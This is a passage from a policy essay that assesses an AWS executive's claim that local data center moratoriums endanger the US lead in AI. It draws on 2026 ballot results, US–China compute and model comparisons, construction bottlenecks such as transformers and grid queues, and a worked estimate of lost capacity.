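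A pause also helps a community bargain, since a company has more reason to answer questions when approval isn't automatic. Shannon Kellogg, an AWS policy executive, seemed to accept part of this in July 2026, saying that calls for moratoriums reflected broader questions about affordability, growth and whether companies build with communities or around them (Lexington Institute, *Shannon Kellogg Full Transcript 7.31.26*, 2026). Kellogg's comments were more sympathetic to host communities than Garman's "losing ticket" remark.

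Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause works only if officials use it to gather data, increase transparency and bring legislators, companies and residents together. The AI Now Institute recommends at least 180 days, so that residents have a meaningful chance to take part. Cleveland's original three-month pause was too short by that standard, though a longer pause costs builders more.

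Those costs are the main argument against moratoriums. Developers may already have paid for land, designs and places in the grid queue. A critic quoted by S&P Global says broad moratoriums create uncertainty that can send projects to places with more predictable rules. Industry representatives in the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) worry that companies may see even a short pause as a sign that a state doesn't want them. If a project leaves for good, the community loses years of property tax for a few months to think. That could be a bad trade for a place like Jay, which had lost its mill and seen earlier redevelopment plans fail.

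As more places restricted data centers, counties and states had less reason to fear losing projects to other places. On 20 July 2026, *Slowing data center construction signals the need for pro-growth reforms* (Dorsey and Wagoner, 2026) named Texas and Florida as the kind of predictable places that would benefit from moratoriums elsewhere. Two weeks later Abbott froze grid connections in Texas, and by early September 37 Florida jurisdictions were in a formal moratorium process. For Garman, the spread of restrictions made the problem worse, because a company could no longer count on finding an easy site in the next state.

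Communities can also get protections without stopping applications. The National League of Cities found at least 28 city and county governments that had passed data center ordinances, and St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits from one developer. In August, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania imposed requirements on energy costs, transparency and environmental protection, and gave municipalities a greater say, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. These approaches suit governments with enough staff and bargaining power. A small county facing its first billion-dollar application has a better case for a pause, if it sets an end date and starts writing the rules at once. Texas's open-ended freeze is harder to defend, because a state has regulators who can write the rules and developers can't plan without an end date.

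### What had become of the measures by December 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which quotes CNBC. *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026) reports that data centers lost 40 of them.

Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists bans, limits on megawatts, zoning referendums, agreements with developers, requirements for voter approval and advisory questions among the measures, so those 40 results do not amount to 40 moratoriums. The 41 places were also not a random sample, because a question usually reaches the ballot where people are already fighting over a project. Even so, it would be hard to argue from such a lopsided margin that a few loud activists had misled local boards about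 what voters wanted.

In Texas, Governor Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had called on him to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) wrote that the state's utility regulator is likely to ask for more authority over data centers when the legislature convenes in January 2027.

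The other deadlines also fall in early 2027. Calvert County's six-month moratorium ends in late February, and Cleveland's ends in mid-January if the city uses its full extension. New York's utility agency must publish proposals for connecting large power users by 12 February, and Hochul planned to seek legislation in 2027 on data centers' tax incentives and infrastructure costs. Lawmakers in at least 15 states had introduced moratorium bills by August 2026, but New York's was still the only statewide moratorium in September.

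Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of an AI Data Center Moratorium Act. VandeHei (2026), in *The data center era that's reshaping America*, cited the bill as a sign that the fight had reached the federal government. Support for a pause had also crossed party lines. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium.

President Trump tried persuasion, saying at a White House event in the summer of 2026 that if he were a mayor or governor with a chance at a big data center, "I would absolutely want it". State legislatures can directly overrule local boards, because cities and counties get their zoning powers from the state. Texas lawmakers moved to limit city bans in industrial zones after San Marcos became the first city in the state to ban data centers, and a state senator asked the attorney general whether counties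 could restrict data centers at all.

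## What it means to lead in AI, and whether a lost lead is permanent

Garman's first two premises are that the countries that lead in AI gain the most from it, and that a country that loses its lead may never get it back. Both depend on what the country is leading in. Lennart Heim, a policy researcher quoted in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026), said companies and governments might be racing towards robots, wide use of AI in the economy, or AI with the general intelligence of a person. He thought the US was clearly ahead on most measures, but added that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have".

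### Five kinds of lead

Most of the figures below come from *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI's running summary of its own findings. "Compute" means the computing power available to train and run AI models.

| Kind of lead | The US and China | What a new US data center adds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models | Every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average | Compute for training, if a leading developer gets it | Epoch AI |
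| Total compute | Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the US and about 10% in China | A direct increase, once it has chips | Epoch AI |
| Advanced chips | Nvidia's estimated output of AI compute in 2026 is more than 25 times Huawei's | A customer for chips | Epoch AI |
| Electricity | China has produced more energy than the US since 2010 | Mostly more demand | Ostrovsky |
| Adoption | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about ten times as much from AI as the six leading Chinese firms | Room to run models for users | Epoch AI |

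Data centers therefore bear directly on total compute and on adoption, and only loosely on the rest.

### How far ahead the best US models are

The seven-month average dates from January 2026 or earlier, and the gap had varied between four and 14 months. Later estimates differ. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that a model from Beijing's Moonshot AI had "all but erased" the US lead. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had shrunk from 9% in May to about 3%.

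The choice of test explains part of this. Kimi K3 beat models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). But a government evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks such as developing exploits. A country can be level in web design while being well behind in breaking into software, which matters far more to the national security that Garman writes about.

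A gap in percent also sounds smaller than the same gap in months. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points on Epoch AI's capability index, a lag of four months. Eight points is about 5% of the score of a leading model from December 2025, and it is also the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A 3% gap on a similar scale would be perhaps two or three months, which is what Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University estimated in the China Daily article. The scales differ, though. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March, and Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% two months later.

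The US most likely still had the best models in late 2026, by two to eight months depending on the task. That is a real lead, but it is too short to support sweeping claims about the country's future.

### Compute and chips

The US lead in compute is much larger. At the end of 2025, five US companies, including Amazon, owned over 70% of the world's AI compute, while Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

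The estimate of China's share is probably too low. It leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s through 2025, or roughly a third of China's total. The H100 is a 2022 chip that researchers use as a unit of compute. The estimate also leaves out compute that Chinese customers rent in other countries, which US export rules generally allow, as Epoch AI notes. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little is public. Still, China's compute would have to be several times the estimates to match that of the United States.

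Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that this will reach 141,000 in early 2028. It now has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

New AI computing capacity is doubling about every nine months worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If China's total grew at that rate, China would need a little over two years to reach what the US has now. By that measure, the US leads by about two years in compute but by only about half a year in models. One reason for the smaller lead in models is that companies other than the top developers hold a lot of AI compute, as Epoch AI points out. Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Heim expects that the gap between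 US and Chinese models would be bigger without it. A new data center lengthens the lead in models only if someone uses it to train a better model.

China is furthest behind in chips. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, so its output equals 23 million H100s, compared with 880,000 for Huawei. Huawei's best chip does about half the arithmetic of an H100. The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. If Huawei uses only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, and its chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

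This lead depends on export controls and on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors. A county board in Maryland can barely affect it. Chip sales to data centers fund Nvidia's next designs, but while demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell any chip that one site doesn't need to another site.

### Electricity and adoption

Electricity is China's advantage. Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, told Ostrovsky that the US is less competitive in energy than in any other main input to AI. For now China lacks the chips to make full use of its electricity. If it got them, through looser export rules or better factories, it could probably power them quickly. This is the strongest support for Garman's urgency in the comparison, because the US has the chips but needs places to run them, and a moratorium makes those harder to find.

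Miller considers revenue the best measure of how widely people use AI, because people pay for what they find useful. By that measure, US companies are far ahead. But revenue undercounts the use of cheap and free models, which are a Chinese strength. According to China Daily, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model and another Chinese model ranked third over the 30 days to early October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models. OpenRouter is only one marketplace and probably attracts price-conscious developers, but its ranking is still hard to reconcile with a tenfold US lead in use.

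Military adoption is the hardest to compare because of secrecy. Data centers clearly matter to US military adoption. In November 2025, Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the US government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its government cloud regions, including those for secret and top secret work (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) takes a wider view than any of these measures. It describes a broad contest between the US and China that tests each country's governance and economic model, as well as its compute and AI models. If that is right, how well the US settles disputes between companies and counties is part of the contest, and it is not clear that overriding the counties would help the US win.

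### Does the leader gain the most?

The simplest reason to think a lost lead could be permanent is that developers with the best models attract customers and investors, whose money lets them buy more compute to train the next model. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding compute in this way faster than the world as a whole.

Standards can work similarly, because better hardware alone won't remove the advantage of a country whose tools developers already use. Nvidia's software is far more mature than Huawei's, so developers get more out of Nvidia's chips. Yu Xiaohui, former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese chips often use different software systems, and that developers lose time adapting models to each.

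Even a few months' lead may matter for security. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned in April 2026 that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away, Axios reported. Whoever has such a model first can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before an enemy finds them. AI also increasingly helps with AI research, so a better model may speed up development of the next one.

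But much of what a leader invents soon reaches everyone else. Anyone with enough hardware can run open-weight models, which are about four months behind the best closed ones. Each unit of compute is also doing more work. Capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI.

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies making competitive models, many from outside the AI industry. If one or two of these companies fail, others can take their place. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first models in 2025 and within a year accounted for nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic. The food delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, trained entirely on Chinese chips, in June 2026, and by the end of the month it was among OpenRouter's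 three most used models.

Garman's premise is strongest for security and for the revenue of AI companies, and much weaker for everyday services such as hospitals and schools. His examples range from hospitals to intelligence analysis. A hospital needs access to a good model, and a four-month-old one made in another country may be enough, but an intelligence agency may need the best model and need to run it in its own country.

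### What could make a lost lead permanent

Garman hedges about whether the US will lose, but not about what would follow. The consequences "would last generations", he writes, without saying how.

AI that speeds up AI research is the most serious candidate for making a lead permanent. Suppose one country's developers build systems that double the pace of research, and a rival's developers do the same seven months later. In those seven months the leader makes progress that would previously have taken 14 months, so the gap in ability doubles. But then the rival speeds up too and remains seven months behind. For the gap to become permanent, each advance would have to bring a larger one without running into limits, or the leader would have to use its months of advantage to hold the rival back, perhaps by sabotage or military pressure. Either could happen, and AI was already doing a growing share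 of the research at leading US developers by late 2026. But for the US to fall permanently behind in this way, China would first have to overtake it with about a seventh as much compute.

Chinese developers' record suggests that a lost lead need not be permanent. Zhang told China Daily that China was two to three years behind the US in large models before DeepSeek's breakthrough, and two to three months behind afterwards. Zhang may be overstating China's progress, but even the eight-month gap that CAISI measured would be a large recovery from two years, and Chinese developers made it while the US was restricting their access to chips. If they could catch up that much under those restrictions, it is hard to see why the US couldn't do the same from its stronger position.

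Compute leads don't last automatically either. AI compute sales are growing about 2.5-fold a year, so roughly 60% of all the AI compute ever sold was sold in the last twelve months. A country's share therefore depends mostly on its recent purchases, and it can lose a lead quickly or regain one quickly if it can still get chips. At that growth rate, if every new US site opened nine months late, the US would have about half the compute it otherwise would, which is still more than three times China's share. Local moratoriums could hardly cause such a widespread delay. The estimate assumes that chips meant for the delayed sites don't go to China instead, which depends on export rules.

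Those export rules may affect the US lead more than counties that block data centers. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced terms for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, although Chinese customs officials at first blocked imports, Ostrovsky writes. The think tank IFP estimated that the rule could allow sales of up to one million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output is higher. By that estimate, a million H200s would provide only slightly more computing power than a year of Huawei's production, since each H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100. A million H200s would still provide more than twelve times the compute at Horinger. The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than its own factories could supply until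 2028 or 2029.

Leads have lasted longest in chip manufacturing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stay ahead through 2030 because Huawei's manufacturers can't buy the most advanced equipment and have to develop their own. If the US lost its lead there, it might need a decade or more to recover it. But that loss would come from what happens to factories in Taiwan or from US trade policy, while Garman's post is about data centers, which house finished chips. It is reasonable to fear that blocking data centers would set the US back a few years, but the idea that the setback would last "generations" is a guess.

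### Whether the race is itself the danger

Some of the people best placed to win the AI race have asked to slow it down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. The US and China also announced an official dialogue on AI that month, before Garman published his post on 2 October.

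These calls rest on the objection that Garman, who worries about the US coming second, has picked the wrong danger. If developers can't reliably control very capable AI, the country that builds it first may be the first to suffer from it, and the other will suffer soon after. Rivals who believe they are in a race also have a reason to skimp on testing, because each month of caution seems to give the other side an advantage. That belief reinforces itself, since a Chinese official who read Garman's post would see it as a strong reason to build more data centers in China.

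Garman's defenders can reply that slower training doesn't require fewer data centers. In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei opposed a general pause but proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Developers could follow that rule while AWS kept building, because data centers also run finished models for customers, store files and stream films. I think this reply mostly works for any one data center, but less well for the whole buildout, because the same chips can often run a model one month and train one the next. The more of these chips there are, the more an agreement to go slowly depends on trust or inspection.

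A lead may also help a country slow down. If US developers were seven months ahead, they could pause for 90 days and still be ahead. Without a lead, any pause would put them behind, and the government would have less to offer China in exchange for Chinese limits. This is a better argument for a lead than any in Garman's post, but it only supports a lead large enough to bargain with. If the US keeps trying to widen its lead, China may refuse to sign any agreement that would keep it in second place.

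### What Amazon stands to gain

Amazon profits if people accept the race argument, whether or not it is true. AWS sells compute, so nearly every use of AI that Garman describes is a possible sale. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, which gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI. When Anthropic grows, Amazon's stake can rise in value and AWS can sell Anthropic more compute.

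The government is also an Amazon customer. On the day Amazon announced its $50 billion plan for federal computing, Garman said in an interview that industry-leading infrastructure was "imperative for our country and the national security". Amazon also wants help from Congress. At a House of Representatives conference in July 2026, AWS policy executive Shannon Kellogg argued that "energy leadership equals AI leadership" and asked for faster permits and regulatory certainty (*Remarks of Shannon Kellogg*, 2026). Kellogg also said that moratoriums don't make America more competitive. Amazon was already making this case in Washington before Garman's post, which made it more forcefully.

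None of this makes the argument wrong, and not all of Amazon's interests favor faster AI development, since the head of Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested, called for a slowdown. But a waiting period for the most advanced training would leave Amazon free to sell compute for everything else, whereas a moratorium on data centers stops it from building them at all.

Amazon's interest also differs from the country's in some cases. If Google or Microsoft built a data center on a site that Amazon had lost, US compute would be the same and only Amazon would be worse off. Amazon can also earn money from data centers abroad, and Kellogg described its infrastructure budget as global, with much of it going to the US. How a data center abroad affects the US lead depends on whether one counts compute by owner or by location.

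## Would local bans reduce US computing power?

When a county refuses a data center, the United States loses computing power only if the company could have built and equipped it there on time and doesn't build it elsewhere in the country. Two of Garman's premises, that the US lead requires fast building at home and that moratoriums would slow building enough to matter, depend on these conditions.

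A data center's opening date depends on the binding constraint, the scarce input that sets the pace of the project, so easing any other shortage changes little. For example, if a site's transformer won't arrive until 2028, a permit granted in early 2027 leads to the same opening date as one granted in 2026.

### What sets the pace of construction

Power availability and delivery times still matter most in where companies build, according to *State of the Market*, a report on the first half of 2026 by the real estate firm CBRE. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) write in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that a new grid connection takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center construction. Speculative requests clog the queue for connections, and SemiAnalysis considers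 311 gigawatts of the data center demand in Texas to be phantom.

Developers can avoid the queue by generating electricity on site, usually from gas. By mid-2026 they had plans for 189 gigawatts of gas power at data centers, about double the total six months earlier, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026). Jenny Martos of Global Energy Monitor, who compiled the figures, said it was nearly impossible to guess which proposals had a real chance of being built.

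Both routes need equipment that takes years to arrive. Large power transformers take an average of 128 weeks from order to delivery, and the biggest take an average of 144, while the building takes about two years, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). A developer who orders an average transformer on the day construction starts will wait about five months for it after the building is finished. An executive at the developer Hut 8 told Utility Dive that "if the gear isn’t onsite, you’re not energizing". Chevron ordered seven gas turbines roughly two years before it signed the Microsoft contract they will serve.

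Chips matter once a data center has power. Jassy said in October 2025 that the industry's bottleneck was "maybe" power and might later move to chips, The Stack reported. By May 2026, Moody's already considered chip shortages a more acute problem than local opposition. In July, Jassy said Amazon would not be able to meet all its demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027 either, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*.

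Skilled workers are also scarce, Killian (2026) reported in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*. But Knuhtsen and colleagues describe large cloud companies raising pay, housing workers on site, and ordering prefabricated sections that need less skilled labor to assemble. The labor shortage therefore raises costs but seldom stops a project.

Tariffs also raise costs more than they stop construction. *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, a 2025 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, put the added cost at $75 billion to $100 billion over five years, equivalent to building 15 to 20 fewer very large data centers. That figure doesn't account for any later tariff changes. By its estimate, federal policy can reduce the number of data centers even without local bans. US factories meet only about 20% of the country's demand for transformers, so tariffs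 on imported transformers raise the price of equipment that is already scarce.

Local approval has recently joined this list, and CBRE now considers it "as critical to site selection as power and fiber availability". Its timing differs from that of the other shortages because developers need zoning approval near the start of a project, and more than four years can pass between buying land and opening the data center. A refusal in 2026 therefore mostly affects computing power in 2028 or later. Shortages of electricity and equipment were more likely to delay data centers due in 2026 and 2027.

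The constraints also interact. The developers of a campus planned for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, chose on-site gas turbines to avoid the grid queue, but this gave opponents more permits to contest, even without a moratorium. The turbines needed air pollution permits. State regulators doubted that the plants could stay under the emissions limit the developers had asked for, received about 7,155 comments, and ordered a public hearing. Oracle switched to fuel cells in April 2026, but those needed a new gas pipeline, and the state had already refused to let the pipeline cross public land. Oracle told investors it would deliver in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect 2029 and write that organized opposition slowed every step.

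### The study behind "up to 50% delayed"

Writing for the research company Sightline Climate on 24 February, Wang (2026) forecast in *Data center outlook* that up to half of the data center capacity due in 2026 would be late. The forecast is widely repeated. The company was tracking 777 data centers larger than 50 megawatts, all announced since 2024, with a combined capacity of 190 gigawatts. About 140 of them, with at least 16 gigawatts, were due to open in 2026. Developers were building only about 5 gigawatts of that. There was no visible construction on the other 11 gigawatts, although a typical build takes 12 to 18 months.

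Wang's figure of 30% to 50% for late capacity in 2026 is a forecast, made when the year had barely begun. It drew on the previous year, when 26% of expected capacity slipped and another 10% of projects quietly moved their dates. The figure is a share of "global data center capacity" (Sightline Climate, 2026), though most of the 5 gigawatts under construction was in the United States (Latitude Media, 2026).

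The forecast doesn't separate the causes either, so the 50% figure can't show how much the country loses to local opposition. Wang blamed power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition together, and called community resistance a "true material driver of attrition", but Sightline had counted only nine cancellations.

In April, Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an article about the industry's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that within days other outlets were reporting that half of all data centers had been canceled. In July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, credited the forecast to a company called Currence. Sightline Climate had changed its name to Currence in June, according to the company profile *19. Currence* (2026), and the July article gives the same figures of 777 projects, 16 gigawatts and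 5 gigawatts. Readers could easily have mistaken the July forecast for a second study that confirmed the first.

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline's list is weighted toward speculative announcements by inexperienced developers, which were never likely to open in 2026. They add that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves. SemiAnalysis sells a rival forecast, so it has a reason to criticize Sightline, but Amazon's numbers support the criticism. Sightline counted nearly 6 gigawatts opening worldwide in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), while Amazon reported that AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity that year. One company is unlikely to have built almost two thirds of the world's new capacity, so Sightline probably missed expansions of older sites, which its list of projects announced since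 2024 would leave out.

The real estate firm JLL estimated that more than 35 gigawatts were under construction in North America, as GlobeSt (2026) reported. That is seven times Sightline's figure, but JLL counted buildings regardless of the year they were due to open.

Even the pessimistic end of Sightline's forecast implies growth. If half of the 16 gigawatts slipped, 8 gigawatts would still open in 2026, a third more than Sightline's record total for 2025. Delayed data centers can still open later, though Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, noted that some may never open. Goldman Sachs later predicted that only 50% to 60% of planned capacity would open in the next two years, according to Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*. Both forecasters therefore expected developers to fall far short of their plans, which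 may be as much because the plans were too ambitious as because of the obstacles.

### A market with almost no empty space

CBRE's figures cover data centers for rent in North America's main markets. They leave out much of what Amazon and other cloud companies build for themselves, but they show how tight supply had become.

| CBRE's main markets, first half of 2026 | Figure | Change from a year earlier |
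|---|---|---|
| Total supply | 10.9 gigawatts | Up 33.7% |
| Vacancy | 1.4% | Down from 1.6% |
| Under construction | 7.5 gigawatts | Up 24.8% |
| Share of construction already leased | 80.4% | Up from 74.3% |

At a vacancy rate of 1.4%, about 150 megawatts were empty across all these markets, less than a third of what AWS had planned for Calvert County. Tenants had also leased most of the unfinished space, leaving less than 1.5 gigawatts available, enough for about six months of demand.

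Almost no data center space is vacant, which supports Garman's argument in one respect. A data center that opens a year late leaves somebody without computing power for that year. If many buildings were empty, a canceled project would do the country little harm, because its customers could rent elsewhere.

But construction reached a record while opposition was growing. It had fallen in late 2025 for the first time since 2020, and CBRE attributed the drop to slow permits, zoning and power, according to GlobeSt (2026). It recovered within six months, the same period in which Data Center Watch recorded nearly $200 billion of blocked or delayed projects.

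The recovery was uneven. Construction grew 16.5% in Northern Virginia, the largest market. CBRE said this was slower than the year before because of limits on land and permits. Construction grew 52.3% in Atlanta, which overtook Northern Virginia as the market with the most under construction. Georgia also had many moratoriums by then, so the comparison doesn't show that developers simply go where there is no local opposition.

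### Lost, moved or postponed

Some refusals only postpone a project. Fortune (2026) reported that the township board in Saline, Michigan, voted 4–1 against a data center there. According to devtake's *A Michigan town voted against a $16B data center*, the developer sued within two days, the township settled five weeks later, and construction began in November 2025. The campus is meant to draw 1.4 gigawatts, so the country kept a very large site after a delay of a few months at most.

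In other cases, local opposition removes only part of a project. Palm Beach County, Florida, rejected the expansion of Project Tango into a large AI data center, but building continued under approvals from 2016 (Lopez, 2026, *Palm Beach County denies Project Tango expansion*). In Utah, the developer of the huge Stratos project halved its plans after residents objected to its water use (Ars Technica, 2026, *We pissed off a lot of people*). That cut reduces US computing power only if the developer could have financed and powered the other half.

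Clear cases of relocation are harder to find, partly because companies rarely announce that one site replaces another. Microsoft dropped a 244-acre site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in 2025 and said it was still looking elsewhere in the county, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft cancels Wisconsin data center after community pushback*. It was also finishing a large AI data center in nearby Mount Pleasant, whose first phase opened in June 2026, according to *Construction of data centers booms, as does opposition* (Juriga and Ray, 2026). Gizmodo reported that Microsoft had announced that project, and a $4 billion second data center nearby, before it gave up Caledonia, so Mount Pleasant is not a clear replacement.

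Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider relocation routine. Large companies hold land in many places, withdraw before a vote they expect to lose, and then resubmit a revised design or go to a friendlier county. National figures are consistent with this. According to Steele's *Data center demand exceeds expectations*, JLL found that newer markets such as West Texas had 64% of North American data center construction at the start of 2026 and 77% by midyear. Cheap land and quick access to power also attract builders to those markets, so opposition explains only part of the shift.

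Developers have abandoned some projects. The Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, would have covered 22 million square feet beside a Civil War battlefield. Planning began in late 2020, and the developer QTS abandoned the project in July 2026 after courts voided the rezonings in a dispute over public notice, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). In Edgecombe County, North Carolina, Energy Storage Solutions dropped a $19.2 billion campus while officials were discussing a two-year moratorium. TMC Insight's *Energy Storage Solutions Drops $19.2 Billion North Carolina Data Center* (2026) attributes the decision to delays, local resistance and investors' concerns. The investors' concerns might have ended the project even with local support.

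Three weeks after Garman's post, Amazon dropped plans for four data centers on a university campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, and will use most of the 122 acres for housing and other development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers*. It also agreed to donate 25 acres and give $5 million to the county's housing fund, and Loudoun will gain an arts center. Amazon did this after talks with local officials, without a moratorium. If it builds the same capacity elsewhere in Virginia, the country will lose very little computing power.

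An American company can also move its capacity abroad and still own it. CBRE lists a $4.3 billion Amazon campus near Calgary among the projects attracted to Alberta by cheap gas, land and low taxes. CBRE does not connect the campus to American moratoriums, but the project shows that a company blocked in the US could build elsewhere.

### An illustration with round numbers

Suppose US developers plan to open 12 gigawatts of data centers at the start of each year for five years, and local opposition delays 5 gigawatts of the first year's plan. Sightline expected roughly 12 gigawatts in the United States for 2026. The 5 gigawatts is close to the 4.7 gigawatts of projects canceled in 2025 because of local opposition, according to a Heatmap Pro count reported in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026).

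Some of the 5 gigawatts opens late, on the same site or elsewhere in the country, and the rest never opens there. The loss over five years is:

5 gigawatts × [(share never built × 5 years) + (share built late × delay in years)]

A gigawatt-year is one gigawatt of capacity available for a year. Without opposition, the new data centers would provide 180 gigawatt-years over the period. The table gives the loss in gigawatt-years, with its share of the 180 in brackets.

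| Share still built in the US | 6 months late | 1 year late | 2 years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.8 (3%) | 7.0 (4%) | 11.5 (6%) |
| 50% | 13.8 (8%) | 15.0 (8%) | 17.5 (10%) |
| 10% | 22.8 (13%) | 23.0 (13%) | 23.5 (13%) |

Lengthening the delay from six months to two years more than doubles the loss when developers rebuild nearly everything, but hardly changes it when they rebuild almost nothing. Reducing the share rebuilt from 90% to 10% increases the loss more than any delay in the table.

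If opponents hold up 5 gigawatts every year instead of once, the five-year loss ranges from 10% of new capacity in the mildest case to 40% in the worst. Even a 40% cut would leave the United States with about four times China's AI computing power. This assumes that the current shares of 72% and 10% are right, that both countries otherwise grow at the same rate, and that the unused chips don't go to China. A cut that large would still be a serious loss for American companies and their customers.

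These numbers probably overstate the damage, because they assume that developers would have opened all 5 gigawatts on time if nobody had objected. If half of those projects were speculative, every loss in the table falls by half. And if the supply of transformers is what limits construction, the loss could be close to zero. Manufacturers have queues three to four years long, and when one buyer drops out, the next takes the slot and uses the transformer for a data center in a different county.

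### Why the moratoriums could still matter

Garman's best argument is that the share of blocked projects developers can rebuild elsewhere will fall as restrictions spread. When a company is refused and tries the next county, that county may pause projects too. This would move the country from the top row of the illustration toward the bottom one, so later moratoriums in a region could do much more harm than the first.

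Builders also have fewer choices than the number of open counties suggests. A large AI campus needs hundreds of megawatts, and most counties are years away from being able to supply that much power. A company that gives up a site beside a power plant, as AWS did at Calvert Cliffs, may have to apply for a new grid connection and wait longer than the moratorium would have lasted.

Delays of months may also matter. The best US models were only two to eight months ahead of China's in late 2026, so a year's delay could erase that lead if it affected the site where a leading developer planned to train its next model. But most moratoriums will never affect such a site, and a developer can often train on chips that it or a cloud company already has running elsewhere.

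Latitude Media reported that local delays were also canceling out the gains from new ways of getting power to data centers faster. If companies solve their electricity problem, local approval is the most likely next limit on construction, and Garman's warning would then be more accurate in 2029 than it was in 2026.

### Why construction kept growing

The main evidence against Garman is that spending forecasts, including those from Moody's and Amazon itself, kept rising while opposition spread.

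Spending is limited evidence of how bans affect computing power, though. Amazon added $20 billion to its 2026 spending plan in July because of higher prices for memory and other components, according to CRN, so the increase may not have bought any more computing power. Companies might also have spent more if local governments had been friendlier to data centers.

Measures of physical capacity are better evidence. In the six months to June, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the data centers that large cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by only about 1%, and its forecast for rented data centers by less than 5%. Both forecasts run to the end of 2026. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals worldwide for data centers above 100 megawatts in the first half of the year, and described the number as still at historic levels despite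 the opposition.

Knuhtsen and colleagues attribute the small effect to the moratoriums' locations. Four Indiana counties that adopted them had no data centers and only early-stage plans. They write that Maine had less than 5 megawatts planned when its legislature passed a statewide pause. That figure must leave out the Jay project, which needed an exemption because the bill covered data centers of 20 megawatts or more. Their broader point is still sound for the first half of 2026, but they published in June, before New York's order, the Texas audit and the summer's wave of local bans.

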